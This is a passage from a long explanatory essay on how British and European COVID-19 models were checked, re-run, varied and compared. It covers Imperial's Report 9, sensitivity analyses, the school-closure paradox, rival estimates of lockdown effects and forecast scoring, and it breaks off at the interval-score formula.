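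Headlines such as Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) made the result sound like a broader endorsement than it was. The University of Cambridge stated in its announcement that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. Nüst and Eglen limit a CODECHECK to the "mechanics" of a computation, meaning whether the code produces the claimed output. They leave other reviewers to judge whether the algorithm is right for the problem. 4TU.ResearchData, a Dutch data archive that offers the same service, tells researchers that a check does not assess the quality of the code either. Eglen's certificate therefore countered Denim's claim that nobody could replicate the results, but it did not address the complaints about missing comments and hidden assumptions.

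### Running the original program

Denim had predicted that the original code might not reproduce the numbers in Report 9 even if Imperial released it. In February 2021, a team with access to the unreleased original code reported reproducing the numbers exactly. This is stronger evidence about Report 9 than Eglen's certificate because the team used the original code. It makes it very unlikely that the published figures contained copying errors or depended on unrecorded adjustments.

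However, the exact match occurred only in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The team could not reproduce the results on a Linux machine, and it did not look for the cause because Imperial no longer supported that version. Small differences in how computers round numbers can send a random simulation down a different path, which would be harmless. A programming error that stays hidden on one system can have the same effect, and it might not be harmless. Imperial College London reports that the reworked code gives the same output on Linux, Mac and Windows for a given seed and number of processor threads.

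### Errors outside the program

Rice and colleagues also repeated the main simulations with the public code, using the original seeds and the input files that Ferguson and colleagues had released, and got essentially the same totals as Report 9. They noticed, however, that one input file left universities open where Report 9 describes closing both schools and universities. The file was for an important package that combined closures with case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of the over-70s. A CODECHECK would not normally reveal such a mismatch, because the program reproduces the table whether or not the table is labelled correctly.

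Mistakes can also enter after the model has run, where an audit of the modellers' code can't catch them. According to the Science Museum Group, civil servants preparing a Downing Street briefing in autumn 2020, before England's second lockdown, introduced a spreadsheet error into projections by SPI-M-O. The error raised the top of the projected range above the peak of the first wave. The corrected projections still allowed for a death rate similar to the first wave's.

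An audit also cannot correct a model's inputs. Rice and colleagues found that CovidSim matched the recorded deaths best with an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, so the program could reproduce its results perfectly at 2.4 and still predict a later epidemic than the one that occurred. To test more than the mechanics, researchers can write a new program from a model's published description, preferably with a different modelling approach, and see whether it supports the same policies. If it does, the original conclusion is less likely to come from a bug or from one group's choice of method.

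Wooldridge judged that critics were perhaps right about the relaxed programming standards, but that the code was not fundamentally flawed. The re-runs support him, at least for the large differences between policies on which the report's conclusions rested. He also thought Britain could have avoided much of the dispute by developing and openly testing a national pandemic model in advance, at a trivial cost compared with the lockdown. *Call for transparency of COVID-19 models* (Barton, Alberti and colleagues, 2020) had appeared in Science on 1 May, five days before Denim's review. These appeals by researchers did not oblige the British government or its advisers to publish the code of models used for policy.

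## What changing the inputs showed

A program that runs correctly still gives a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong, and several inputs to the model in Report 9 were guesses. Researchers can find out how much this matters by changing the inputs and running the model again. Ferguson and colleagues had done some of this, repeating their simulations of suppression for four values of R0 and five "triggers", the weekly numbers of new intensive care patients at which distancing and closures begin.

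### The spread in Report 9's tables

The table below gives some of their results for Great Britain over two years. The four measures are case isolation, household quarantine, distancing of the whole population, and closure of schools and universities.

| R0 | Deaths with no measures | Deaths with all four measures, trigger 60 | Deaths with all four measures, trigger 400 | Peak intensive care beds without closures, trigger 60 |
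|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 5,600 | 26,000 | 3,300 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 6,900 | 31,000 | 7,600 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 8,700 | 39,000 | 11,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 | 15,000 |

Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 adds about a third to the deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic, but it more than doubles deaths when all four measures are used with the lowest trigger, 60 new intensive care patients a week. Raising the trigger to 400 has an even larger effect, multiplying deaths by between four and five. The trigger is a policy choice, so even a modeller who knew R0 exactly would have had to guess how soon ministers would act.

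The warning was therefore much steadier than the estimate of what the remedy would achieve. An uncontrolled epidemic already infects about 80% of the population at an R0 of 2.0, so a higher R0 can't add much. Suppression keeps the epidemic far below that ceiling, and the result then depends on whether Rt is slightly above or slightly below 1. If measures prevent a share c of transmission while nearly everyone is still susceptible, then

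Rt = R0·(1 − c)

With c at 60%, raising R0 by only 8%, from 2.4 to 2.6, raises Rt from 0.96 to 1.04, so the epidemic grows instead of shrinking.

Under suppression, the uncertainty is smaller in absolute numbers, and the highest death toll with all four measures is still less than a tenth of the toll with none. Taking all four measures therefore results in fewer deaths than taking none for every change of input in the table.

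The choice between packages is less secure. In their summary, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that suppression would need at least population-wide distancing, case isolation and household quarantine, and possibly closures. In their discussion, they included closures in the minimum and left out quarantine. The last column of the table suggests a reason for the difference. Without closures, peak demand stays within the roughly 5,000 available beds at an R0 of 2.0 but exceeds them at 2.2 and above.

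Ferguson and colleagues called policies with triggers robust to uncertainty in R0, and for hospital demand they were, within the range they tested. With all four measures and a trigger of 200, peak demand rises only from 1,900 beds to 3,400 as R0 goes from 2.0 to 2.6. But the policy limits demand by keeping distancing in force for longer, from 57% of the time at the lowest R0 to 83% at the highest. This shifts the uncertainty from the number of beds needed to the length of the restrictions. It also leaves little room to extend distancing further if R0 is 3, a value that later evidence supported.

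### Nineteen inputs out of 940

A team led by researchers at University College London and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, examined far more inputs than R0 and the trigger (CWI, 2021). They counted 940 in the public version of CovidSim, including every entry in lists of values and many settings that the COVID-19 simulations did not use, such as those for vaccination.

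With advice from Imperial's developers, the team chose 60 inputs for exploratory runs. For the main analysis, it kept the 19 that mattered most. These described the virus, the interventions and the places where people meet. The team set lower and upper limits for each input from data or expert opinion, and treated all values in between as equally likely.

Trying just three values of each input in every combination would take 3^19 runs, or more than a billion. The team instead used a method that starts with a single value for every input and fits a simple approximation to the results. It then adds further values for the inputs where the approximation does worst. This reduced the work to about 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, both with all four measures in force:

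- **Strict scenario:** R0 is 2.4, and distancing and closures start at 60 new intensive care patients a week and stop at 15.
- **Loose scenario:** R0 is 2.6, and the measures start at 400 patients a week and stop at 300.

For the strict scenario, the average over the team's runs was almost double the 9,500 deaths that the public code gives with the original inputs, and some unlikely but possible combinations of inputs gave five to six times the figure in Report 9. Deaths could not fall far below an already low number, but they could rise a long way if several inputs turned out badly. In both scenarios, the result from the original inputs lay near the bottom of the range holding 68% of the distribution, so the published figures for suppression were optimistic even compared with the model's other results. In the loose scenario, deaths reached 50,000 after about 600 days with the original inputs,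 but in less than 200 days with other reasonable inputs.

To find out which inputs caused this spread, the team calculated first-order Sobol indices. The index of input i is

S_i = V_i / V

V is the variance of projected deaths when all 19 inputs vary. Averaging the deaths over all the other inputs gives one average for each value of input i, and V_i is the variance of these averages. The index is V_i/V, so an index of 0.4 means that the input accounts for 40% of the variance by itself. If the inputs act independently, the indices add up to 1. Any shortfall comes from interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

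Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in the strict scenario and two-thirds in the loose one. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the effect of distancing on contacts in the community. The latent period dominated only briefly, early in the epidemic. The separate effects of all 19 inputs added up to a little under 80% of the variance in the strict scenario and roughly 90% in the loose one.

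CWI points out that only the latent period is biological, while government policy can influence the other two. More laboratory work would therefore have removed only part of the uncertainty. *Reasonable Worst-Case Planning Scenario* (2020), a planning document by SAGE's secretariat, illustrates how much behaviour matters with two projections for the UK from 30 March to early September, which differ in how well people comply with the restrictions. With poor compliance, Rt falls to just below 1 and about 50,000 people die. With good compliance, Rt falls to 0.6 and the weekly deaths add up to about 6,000.

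### What "300%" means

The team also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty in its inputs. They used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean and so can compare quantities in different units, such as days and deaths. They divided the average coefficient of the output by the average coefficient of the inputs to get the amplification ratio.

| Scenario | Inputs | Output | Ratio |
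|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.195 | 0.610 | 3.13 |
| Loose | 0.195 | 0.387 | 1.99 |

For a uniform distribution, a coefficient of 0.195 corresponds to a range of about a third on either side of the central value. The team described the ratio of 3.13 as an amplification of 300%. This means that the projected deaths varied about three times as much as the inputs, relative to their averages, not that the projections were 300% too high.

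Epidemics amplify small differences, so a high ratio need not be a fault in the model. If infections double every 3 days, they increase 1,024-fold in 30 days. If the doubling time is 10% longer, at 3.3 days, they increase only about 545-fold. Any realistic model of uncontrolled growth must reproduce this sensitivity. The ratio also depends on the average outcome, and the strict scenario has the higher ratio partly because strict control makes the average number of deaths small.

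Even with all this variation, the simulations did not match the recorded deaths well. The strict scenario clearly produced too few deaths. The loose one came closer, but in both the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Estimating the triggers from data did not solve the problem. The 19 inputs varied, but R0 and the triggers stayed fixed within each scenario, so the 95% intervals reflected uncertainty about those inputs but not about the scenario itself. A minister could easily have mistaken such an interval for the full range of possible outcomes.

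Report 9 had not claimed that its inputs would reproduce the deaths of the following months, so this is not strictly a failed forecast. But it shows that adding error bars alone would not have made the report's projections of deaths under suppression reliable.

### A faster epidemic than the model assumed

In their replication of Report 9, Rice and colleagues changed the scenario until the model fit. They adjusted the start of the epidemic so that about 15,600 people had died by 9 April, most of whom had caught the virus before the restrictions. They then simulated the four measures for 91 days from late March with several values of R0 and compared the results with deaths up to June. The best fit came from an R0 of 3.0 to 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic than in Report 9.

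Rice and colleagues concluded that CovidSim would have produced a good forecast with an R0 of about 3.5. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they chose the value using deaths that had not yet occurred in March. The fit shows that the model could describe the first wave, but not that anyone could have used it to predict the wave. They also acknowledge that changing other inputs could have fitted the same data.

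Antibody surveys give some reason for caution. In the best-fitting run, about 10% of the population caught the virus in the first wave, whereas surveys at the time found antibodies in about 5%. Rice and colleagues say the surveys may have missed some past infections. They also note that many deaths occurred in care homes, which the model did not represent separately. The model may therefore have matched the number of deaths with too many infections and too low a risk of death per infection.

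A higher R0 makes infections grow faster, which matters a great deal for timing. Over 14 days, infections increase 7-fold if they double every 5 days and 25-fold if they double every 3 days. Ferguson and colleagues introduced infections into their simulation at the five-day rate. Rice and colleagues consider a three-day doubling time possible for Britain in early March.

The two-week period matters because Ferguson and colleagues expected new restrictions to take two to three weeks to visibly affect hospital admissions. Suppose hospitals admit 100 patients on the day a government acts, all of whom caught the virus 14 days earlier. Daily infections have grown since then, so two weeks later hospitals would admit about 700 patients a day in the slower epidemic and 2,500 in the faster one. The government could not prevent those admissions, because the patients were already infected when it acted.

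By 29 March, the official *Reasonable Worst-Case Planning Scenario* used a faster growth rate, with a doubling time of 3.3 days before restrictions and a reproduction number of 2.8. At that rate, infections grow 19-fold in two weeks. The higher R0 barely changes the model's estimate of half a million deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic, so an analyst who judged the model by that estimate would hardly have noticed that it greatly overstated the time left to act.

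### Why closing schools raised the death toll

Rice and colleagues also set out to explain why adding school closure to the best temporary package in Report 9 increased total deaths. Their accepted manuscript, *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality* (2020), separates results for the period when the main measures are in force from those for the whole simulation. The figures below are for the UK, with an R0 of 2.4 and measures that start once 100 people have needed intensive care.

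| Package | Peak beds during measures | Peak beds overall | Deaths during measures | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation, quarantine, distancing of over-70s | 62,000 | 62,000 | 177,000 | 262,000 |
| The same with school closure | 33,000 | 51,000 | 75,000 | 357,000 |
| Isolation and quarantine | 87,000 | 87,000 | 252,000 | 355,000 |
| The same with distancing for everyone | 8,000 | 115,000 | 21,000 | 440,000 |

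School closure more than halves the deaths during the three months and then adds so many later that the total rises by 36%. In the model this happens in several steps:

1. With schools open, the virus passes through the younger population in a single wave while the over-70s keep their distance. Many young people become immune, and relatively few of them die.
2. With schools closed, the first wave is much smaller, and most young people remain susceptible.
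3. Schools reopen and the other main measures end. A second wave spreads mainly among the young and causes few deaths at first.
4. A month later the over-70s resume their normal contacts, at a time when many people around them are infectious. A third wave reaches the elderly and causes most of the additional deaths.

The result depends on how sharply the risk of death rises with age. Ferguson and colleagues used an infection fatality rate of 0.03% for people in their twenties and 9.3% for those over 80, so one infection in the older group led to as many deaths as about 300 in the younger. A policy can therefore reduce infections and still increase deaths if it shifts infections towards older people.

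A more familiar objection to closing schools is that children at home infect their parents and grandparents. Rice and colleagues tested this by increasing household contacts, at most doubling them. This had little effect compared with the closure itself, which increased total deaths in every run. The order in which age groups lost their protection mattered much more than household contacts.

### What happens when measures return

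All of this assumes that the measures end after three or four months and that nobody reintroduces them as deaths rise again. Richard James, a retired general practitioner, pointed this out in a response to the BMJ and warned that readers could easily miss it. Two members of the government's modelling committee made the same objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*. Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh called the scenario "probably unrealistic", since the government was already reimposing measures. Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick added that distancing the over-70s is easy to model but very hard in practice, because many of them depend on carers.

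Report 9's tables support the objection. In the suppression scenarios, distancing and closures return whenever intensive care cases pass the trigger. With an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 60, adding school closure to the other three measures reduces deaths over two years from 85,000 to 8,700. So in the same model, school closure can raise or lower deaths, depending on what the government does afterwards. R0 and the IFR are the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from uncertainty about the virus.

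The University of Edinburgh left this condition out of the title of its news release on the research, *Shutting schools increases Covid-19 deaths, study finds*. It did include the condition in the text, writing that the second wave would outgrow the first "unless interventions are re-implemented".

Rice and colleagues replied that James had made "an important point" and accepted that the timing and height of a second wave depended heavily on later policy, but they maintained that their conclusion about schools was robust. It does hold when the trigger or household contacts are changed, provided that the measures are temporary and no vaccine arrives. They also found that a first lockdown of 211 days was sometimes enough to prevent a second wave, but that even 300 days did not guarantee it. This answers part of the objection, since extending the measures may only postpone the deaths. But postponement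 has value if a vaccine is on the way. In the simulation with school closure, 282,000 of the 357,000 deaths occur after the main measures end, and a vaccine could have prevented many of them.

The period over which researchers count deaths can also decide the result. Heger, Akdogan and Schott (2023), in *On the Impact of School Closures on COVID-19 Transmission in Germany*, simulated individual people in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate between October 2020 and February 2021, and found that school closures reduced deaths by a factor of 2.5. This need not contradict Rice and colleagues, because closures in CovidSim also reduced deaths, by a factor of 2.4, while the measures lasted. The German simulation stopped in February, so it would have missed any deaths that closures only postponed beyond then.

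Influenza models had produced similar results before 2020. *The Effects of School Closures on Influenza Outbreaks and Pandemics*, a review of simulation studies, includes a model in which closing schools reduced deaths by up to 17% or increased them by almost 10%, depending on when the closures began and how long they lasted. The mechanism was different, because closures in that model increased contacts with people outside school age, who were more likely to die if infected.

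In *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues (2025) studied the closures that took place instead of an artificial scenario. They fitted a compartmental model that included vaccination and the later variants to deaths in 74 countries from 2020 to 2022, then reran it with schools open throughout. Their central estimates were that closures reduced deaths in 65 countries and increased them in nine. The largest estimated increase was in the UK, at 7% more deaths, with a 95% interval from 17% more to 1% fewer. The central estimate for peak hospital pressure in the UK was a 28% reduction, but the interval ran from a 59% increase to a 49% reduction.

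This gives some support to the mechanism Rice and colleagues described, because Ragonnet and colleagues also attribute some of the extra deaths to infections shifting towards older people. They attribute the rest to more infections falling in the period of the more dangerous Delta variant, which nobody could have modelled in March 2020. The estimated increase is about a fifth as large as the 36% increase in CovidSim, and even its direction is uncertain. Their comparison also changes only school contacts and assumes that people would otherwise have behaved as they did. With schools open in the spring of 2020, worried parents might have kept their children at home anyway.

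## What rival models made of the same data

Varying one model's inputs doesn't change its account of causes, but rival models can fit the same deaths with quite different accounts. In late March 2020, Lourenço, Paton and colleagues released *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread highlight the immediate need for large-scale serological surveys*, which fitted the SIR equations to early deaths in the UK and Italy. In three versions of this University of Oxford model, the share of people in the UK infected by 19 March was 36%, 40% or 68%. On 16 March, Ferguson and colleagues had published projections in which nearly all the infections and deaths were still to come.

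### One death count, several epidemics

The Oxford model assumes that only a small fraction of the population, ρ, is vulnerable to severe disease. A vulnerable person who catches the virus dies with a probability θ of about 14%, and on average 17 days pass between infection and death. If z is the share of the population that has caught the virus, the total number of deaths by day t is

deaths(t) = N·ρ·θ·z(t − 17)

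Because the population N is known and the researchers took θ from earlier studies, the death count determines only the product ρ·z. Halving ρ and doubling z gives the same number of deaths, so the data cannot show which combination is right, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Suppose a country of 67 million people has had 140 deaths so far. With θ at 14%, the values in each row of this table would produce all 140 deaths.

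| Vulnerable share (ρ) | Deaths per infection (ρ·θ) | Infections 17 days earlier | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 0.9% | 16,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 100,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 0.014% | 1,000,000 | 1.5% |

The first row has the IFR of Report 9, and the other two have the values of ρ behind the Oxford group's three results. If infections double every three days, they grow about 50-fold in 17 days. By the day of the count, about 1% of the population has caught the virus in the first row and about 8% in the second. In the third row most of the population has, and the epidemic is running out of people to infect. (The Oxford group's own shares are higher partly because infections grow faster in its model.)

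The shape of the death curve doesn't help much at this stage. An epidemic slows as it runs out of susceptible people, but deaths don't slow until 17 days later. Lourenço and colleagues used the first 15 days of British deaths, to avoid any effect of control measures, so their data ended too early to show this slowdown.

They did not claim to know ρ. They described the trade-off between vulnerability and immunity and called urgently for antibody surveys to resolve it. Their sensitivity analysis included a ρ of 10%, which implies a higher IFR than Report 9's. But the three scenarios for which they gave British percentages all had a ρ of about 1% or less, and public discussion soon turned to the idea that half the country had caught the virus.

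Sayburn (2020) collected other scientists' objections for the BMJ. Paul Hunter of the University of East Anglia criticised the assumption that everybody mixes with everybody and said it was far too early to know how many people were vulnerable. Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that researchers had swabbed everyone in several Italian villages and the results were "nowhere near" the Oxford scenario. Mark Woolhouse thought the hypothesis, if correct, would greatly change long-term expectations but not current policy, since hospitals faced the same surge either way.

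The death toll soon ruled out the most extreme version. With a ρ of 0.1%, the virus could kill only about 9,400 people in the UK even if it infected everyone, and Rice and colleagues put the toll by 9 April at about 15,600. With a ρ of 1%, the ceiling is about 94,000, so deaths that spring could not rule that version out. It was much harder to reconcile with antibody surveys, which detect past infections that swabs and case counts miss. British surveys in the first wave found antibodies in 5% of people, a seventh of the lowest Oxford figure for 19 March, and the surveys can hardly have missed six infections out of seven.

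### Estimating what the measures did

By May, governments were deciding which restrictions to lift and needed to know what each one had achieved. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), from Imperial College London, used deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May. The team avoided the Oxford group's problem by fixing the IFR in advance, which let them calculate infections from deaths. They estimated that 5.1% of people in the UK and 5.5% in Spain had been infected, and reported that a large Spanish antibody survey agreed very closely with their estimate for Spain.

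The reproduction number in their model depends on the measures in force:

Rt = R0·exp(−Σ αk·Ik,t)

Ik,t is 1 if measure k is in force on day t and 0 otherwise, and αk is the measure's strength. A measure in force therefore multiplies Rt by exp(−αk). An α of 1.66, for instance, would cut transmission by 81%, reducing an Rt of 3.8 to 0.72. The five measures were school closure, isolation of cases, a ban on public events, advice to keep a distance, and lockdown. Each country had its own R0. The researchers assumed that each measure had the same relative effect everywhere, except that the last measure a country introduced could have an additional effect specific to that country.

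Averaged over the 11 countries, Rt fell from 3.8 to 0.66, a reduction of 82%. Flaxman and colleagues attributed an 81% reduction to lockdown (95% credible interval 75% to 87%) and said the separate effects of the other measures were "not identifiable". They also estimated that the measures together had averted 3.1 million deaths.

Reviewers at Johns Hopkins called the estimates credible. The Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives, according to *The coronavirus response*, an article on how such models shaped policy. But the figure of 3.1 million should be read with caution. It is more than 0.8% of the 375 million people in the study, so at an IFR of around 1% most of them would have had to catch the virus by early May. As Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged, it also leaves out people's own reactions to the epidemic and the extra deaths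 in overwhelmed hospitals. The half million in Report 9 leaves out both too.

The formula also allows Rt to change only on days when a government introduces a measure. If people began to stay at home a week before a lockdown because the news frightened them, the model has no term for their decision and attributes the resulting fall in Rt to whichever measure was nearest in time.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) objected in a commentary that Rt also declines by itself as the virus runs out of susceptible people. This is true in principle, but when about 4% of a population has caught the virus, the effect reduces Rt by only about 4%. It would explain much more of the fall if far more people had been infected, so the antibody surveys, which estimate how many had been, matter here too.

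### Measures introduced days apart

Suppose two measures begin on the same day and Rt falls from 3 to 0.75. Each may have halved transmission, or one may have cut it by 75% while the other had no effect. Both explanations fit the data equally well because the data determine only the sum α1 + α2.

Starting the measures five days apart helps less than one might expect. Only the first measure is in force during those five days, but the deaths caused by infections in that time come about three weeks later on average and are spread over a much longer period. They therefore overlap with deaths from infections on the days before and after. In the countries that Flaxman and colleagues studied, governments introduced nearly all their measures between 2 and 29 March.

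Data from countries that acted in a different order can supply the missing information, but only if each measure works about equally well in all of them. Even data from many countries may not be enough. Rothe (2021), in *Multiple testing and the effect of NPIs on the spread of SARS-CoV-2*, made the same objection to an analysis of 131 countries, because governments had often changed several measures together or in quick succession.

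Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, yet its Rt also fell below 1. Soltesz, of Lund University, and other Swedish researchers re-ran the published code to find out which measure accounted for this in the model. In the model, the ban on public events reduced Rt in Sweden by 71% (95% interval 59% to 81%), while the same ban had a mean effect of less than 2% in the other ten countries. Soltesz found it "almost too good to be true" that the only country without a lockdown had a different measure that was unusually effective.

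The additional effect for each country's last measure made this possible. An earlier version of the model had this flexibility only for lockdown. When the Swedish team removed the additional effect, the model no longer fitted the Swedish deaths well.

The team then changed which Swedish measure counted as last. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and a modeller can reasonably take either date as the start of the ban. Modellers can also disagree about whether Sweden closed its schools, since older students moved online while younger children stayed in class. In each version, the model attributed most of the fall in Rt to whichever measure came last. In the other countries, the last measure was usually lockdown.

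The Swedish researchers considered it indisputable that the measures together had slowed the virus, but thought the data could not show how much each had contributed, lockdown included. They also warned that a narrow interval well above zero doesn't prove that an effect is identifiable, because the structure of a model can make an interval narrow even when the data contain little information about the effect. Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread*, later used information theory to study the problem, with the Imperial model as their example.

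Flaxman and colleagues published a reply in the same volume of Nature as the criticism. Their original paper already contained some support for the lockdown estimate. When they let the effect vary freely between countries, it remained large in every one, and they also repeated the analysis leaving out one country at a time. These checks address the concern that one country determined the result, but not the Swedish objection, because in all of them Rt still changed only when a measure began.

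### Adding data on movement

For the United States, Imperial researchers had used a model in which Rt depends on how much people move around instead of on the dates of measures. *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent*, published in 2021, compared the two approaches and a third that combined them. It applied all three to the original 11 European countries and three more, over two periods.

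| What Rt depends on | Result for lockdown |
|---|---|
| Dates of measures | The most effective measure in the original 11 countries |
| Movement | Little or no benefit, because Rt was usually very low already when lockdown began |
| Both | No consistent effect, while banning public events helped |

The model based on movement alone had the best statistical support in both periods. The researchers concluded that estimates of the measures' effects are not robust.

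The comparison shows that the 81% for lockdown depended on the choice of model, but it is weaker evidence that lockdowns did nothing. Lockdowns are supposed to work by reducing movement, so once a model includes movement, its lockdown term measures only what they achieved in other ways, which may well be little. The finding about timing is more damaging, because if Rt was already low when lockdowns began, something earlier had reduced it. That could have been fear of the virus or the earlier measures, and a better fit to movement data cannot show which.

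One way to separate a measure's effect from that of voluntary changes in behaviour is to compare places that imposed the measure with similar places that had not yet done so, since frightened people stay at home in both. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three methods on data from the United States and got quite different estimates. Methods without such a comparison group tended to give larger estimates, because people had changed their behaviour voluntarily at the same time as the measures were imposed.

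### Estimates with the robustness tests built in

Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, started from Flaxman's model and tried to make its estimates less fragile. They used 41 countries instead of 11, included reported cases as well as deaths, and let every measure's effect vary between countries. They did not need the total number of infections, so they avoided assuming an IFR. For any two measures, there were on average 504 days, summed across countries, when one was in force without the other.

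They then repeated the analysis under 206 alternative conditions. They called a median reduction in Rt small if it was below 17.5%, large if it was above 35%, and moderate in between. The last column of the table shows how often each measure fell into its most common category.

| Measure | Reduction in Rt (95% prediction interval) | Category across the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% (0% to 40%) | Moderate in 81% |
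| Gatherings limited to 100 | 34% (12% to 52%) | Moderate in 66% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 | 42% (17% to 60%) | Large in 99% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% (−8% to 40%) | Moderate in 58% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% (−3% to 49%) | Moderate in 98% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% (16% to 54%) | Large in 96% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to the rest | 13% (−5% to 31%) | Small in 96% |

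The 13% for stay-at-home orders and Flaxman's 81% for lockdown measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. Brauner and colleagues estimated only what a stay-at-home order added when governments already had other measures in place, and they almost always had every other one. Flaxman's lockdown estimate includes the effects of several of those measures.

Brauner and colleagues estimated that all the measures together reduced Rt by 77% (67% to 85%), close to the 82% estimated by Flaxman and colleagues. The evidence that the whole package coincided with a large fall in transmission is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much each measure contributed. The combined estimate was enough for a government deciding in March whether to act at all, but one deciding in May what to reopen needed to know the effect of each measure.

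Brauner and colleagues thought some countries could have brought Rt below 1 without a stay-at-home order. At the study's average R0 of 3.3, closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to 10 people would probably have been enough. By the central estimates, these three measures together leave 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58, or 29%, of transmission. That gives an Rt of 0.97, so a slightly higher R0 or slightly weaker measures would have allowed the epidemic to grow.

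The estimate for schools was stable but harder to interpret. Most countries closed schools and universities at almost the same time, so Brauner and colleagues could not separate their effects. Closing schools may also have convinced parents that the danger was serious, and their caution would then count as an effect of the closure. The estimate also covers transmission only while the closures lasted, whereas Rice and colleagues studied the eventual death toll.

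### What agreement among variants can establish

A few months earlier, much the same team had looked more closely at the structure of these models. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) compared eight models, including Flaxman's, under more than 600 conditions. In one model, the effects of measures added up instead of multiplying. Others differed in how infections generated new infections, or let effects vary by country.

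The most important difference was whether a model included "transmission noise", random variation in how fast the epidemic grows. This noise can account for influences that nobody recorded, such as private caution, so that the estimates for the measures include less of their effect. Models with the noise predicted cases and deaths better in six countries held back for testing. Their estimates also changed less when the researchers left out one of the recorded measures or added new ones.

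Sharma and colleagues therefore dropped the two models without noise, one of them Flaxman's, before the final comparison. In the remaining six, closing schools and universities together was consistently among the most effective measures, and stay-at-home orders and mask mandates were among the least effective. Lower limits on gathering size worked better than higher ones. The size of some effects was less certain. For limits of 100 people, the estimates from two closely related models differed substantially depending on whether they used cases as well as deaths.

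Sharma and colleagues described their earlier results as "remarkably robust". They had good reasons for excluding the two models, but the description applies only to the models they kept. A minister told only that six models agreed would not have known that the team had excluded the best-known one.

They also proved what such an estimate represents when a measure's true effect varies. In one version of the model, with the strengths of the other measures held fixed, the best estimate of exp(−αi) is the geometric mean of Rt over all days with measure i in force, divided by the geometric mean that the model predicts for the same days without it. Suppose a mask mandate reduces Rt from 3.0 to 1.8 in a country with no other measures, and from 1.0 to 0.9 in a country under lockdown. With equal numbers of days from each country, the estimated reduction is 27%, although the true reductions are 40%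 and 10%. In the real data, mask mandates began only when several other measures were in force. The low estimate is therefore weak evidence of what masks would do in a country that had otherwise reopened.

A large number of variants can also make such a test look broader than it is. Of the 206 conditions that Brauner and colleagues ran, 125 combined different assumptions about three time intervals, such as the delay between infection and death, and another 42 left out countries. Only three changed the structure of the model, and 14 tested for unrecorded influences. The finding that the effect was "large in 96% of conditions" therefore shows that the result did not depend on the particular delays or countries chosen. That is useful, but much more limited than a 96% probability that the effect was large.

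Variants of a model can agree and still share an error. A reviewer of the Sharma paper for NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, thought the assumptions that the team had varied were unlikely to affect the conclusions. The reviewer pointed instead to the assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of measures and the spread of the virus. The researchers accepted that this assumption was critical and added tests that brought in further measures from another dataset. Such tests can detect the influence of measures that another database recorded, but they reveal much less about the influence of fear, which databases of government policies don't record. Comparing results from independent teams with different data and methods would be a harder test, though even those teams may share an error.

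Good predictions can't show which measures worked either. Brauner and colleagues reported well-calibrated forecasts of up to two months for countries left out of the model's data. But if two measures nearly always occur together, a model can predict just as well with the effect assigned to the wrong one. The error would affect its predictions only when a government lifts one measure and keeps the other. The researchers could not test this, because they ended the analysis for each country when that country first lifted a measure.

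Later reviewers had to combine studies that differed in all these ways. Earlier meta-analyses had selected different studies, and *The methodologies to assess the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19*, a systematic review, attributes this to large differences in method. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a rapid review, summarised its findings in words because the studies varied widely and many modelling papers gave no numerical estimates with intervals. The dispute was still going in 2025, when *Uncertainty and Inconsistency of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Effects* (Müller, Padberg and colleagues) compared rival statistical models.

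## How single models' forecasts scored against the outcome

A forecast of next week's deaths can be checked against the count a week later. Estimates of what lockdowns achieved had no such direct test, because nobody could observe the same country in the same spring without a lockdown. From spring 2020, researchers compared individual models' forecasts with the deaths that followed, and soon disagreed about whether this was a fair test.

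### Scoring an uncertain forecast

A forecast of a single number can be scored by its error. Most epidemic forecasters also give intervals, such as 400 to 1,400 deaths with 95% probability. Interval coverage is how often the outcome falls inside such intervals, and it should be about 95% for good 95% intervals. Coverage alone is a poor score because a forecaster can raise it by making every interval very wide.

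Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a score that also takes width into account. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

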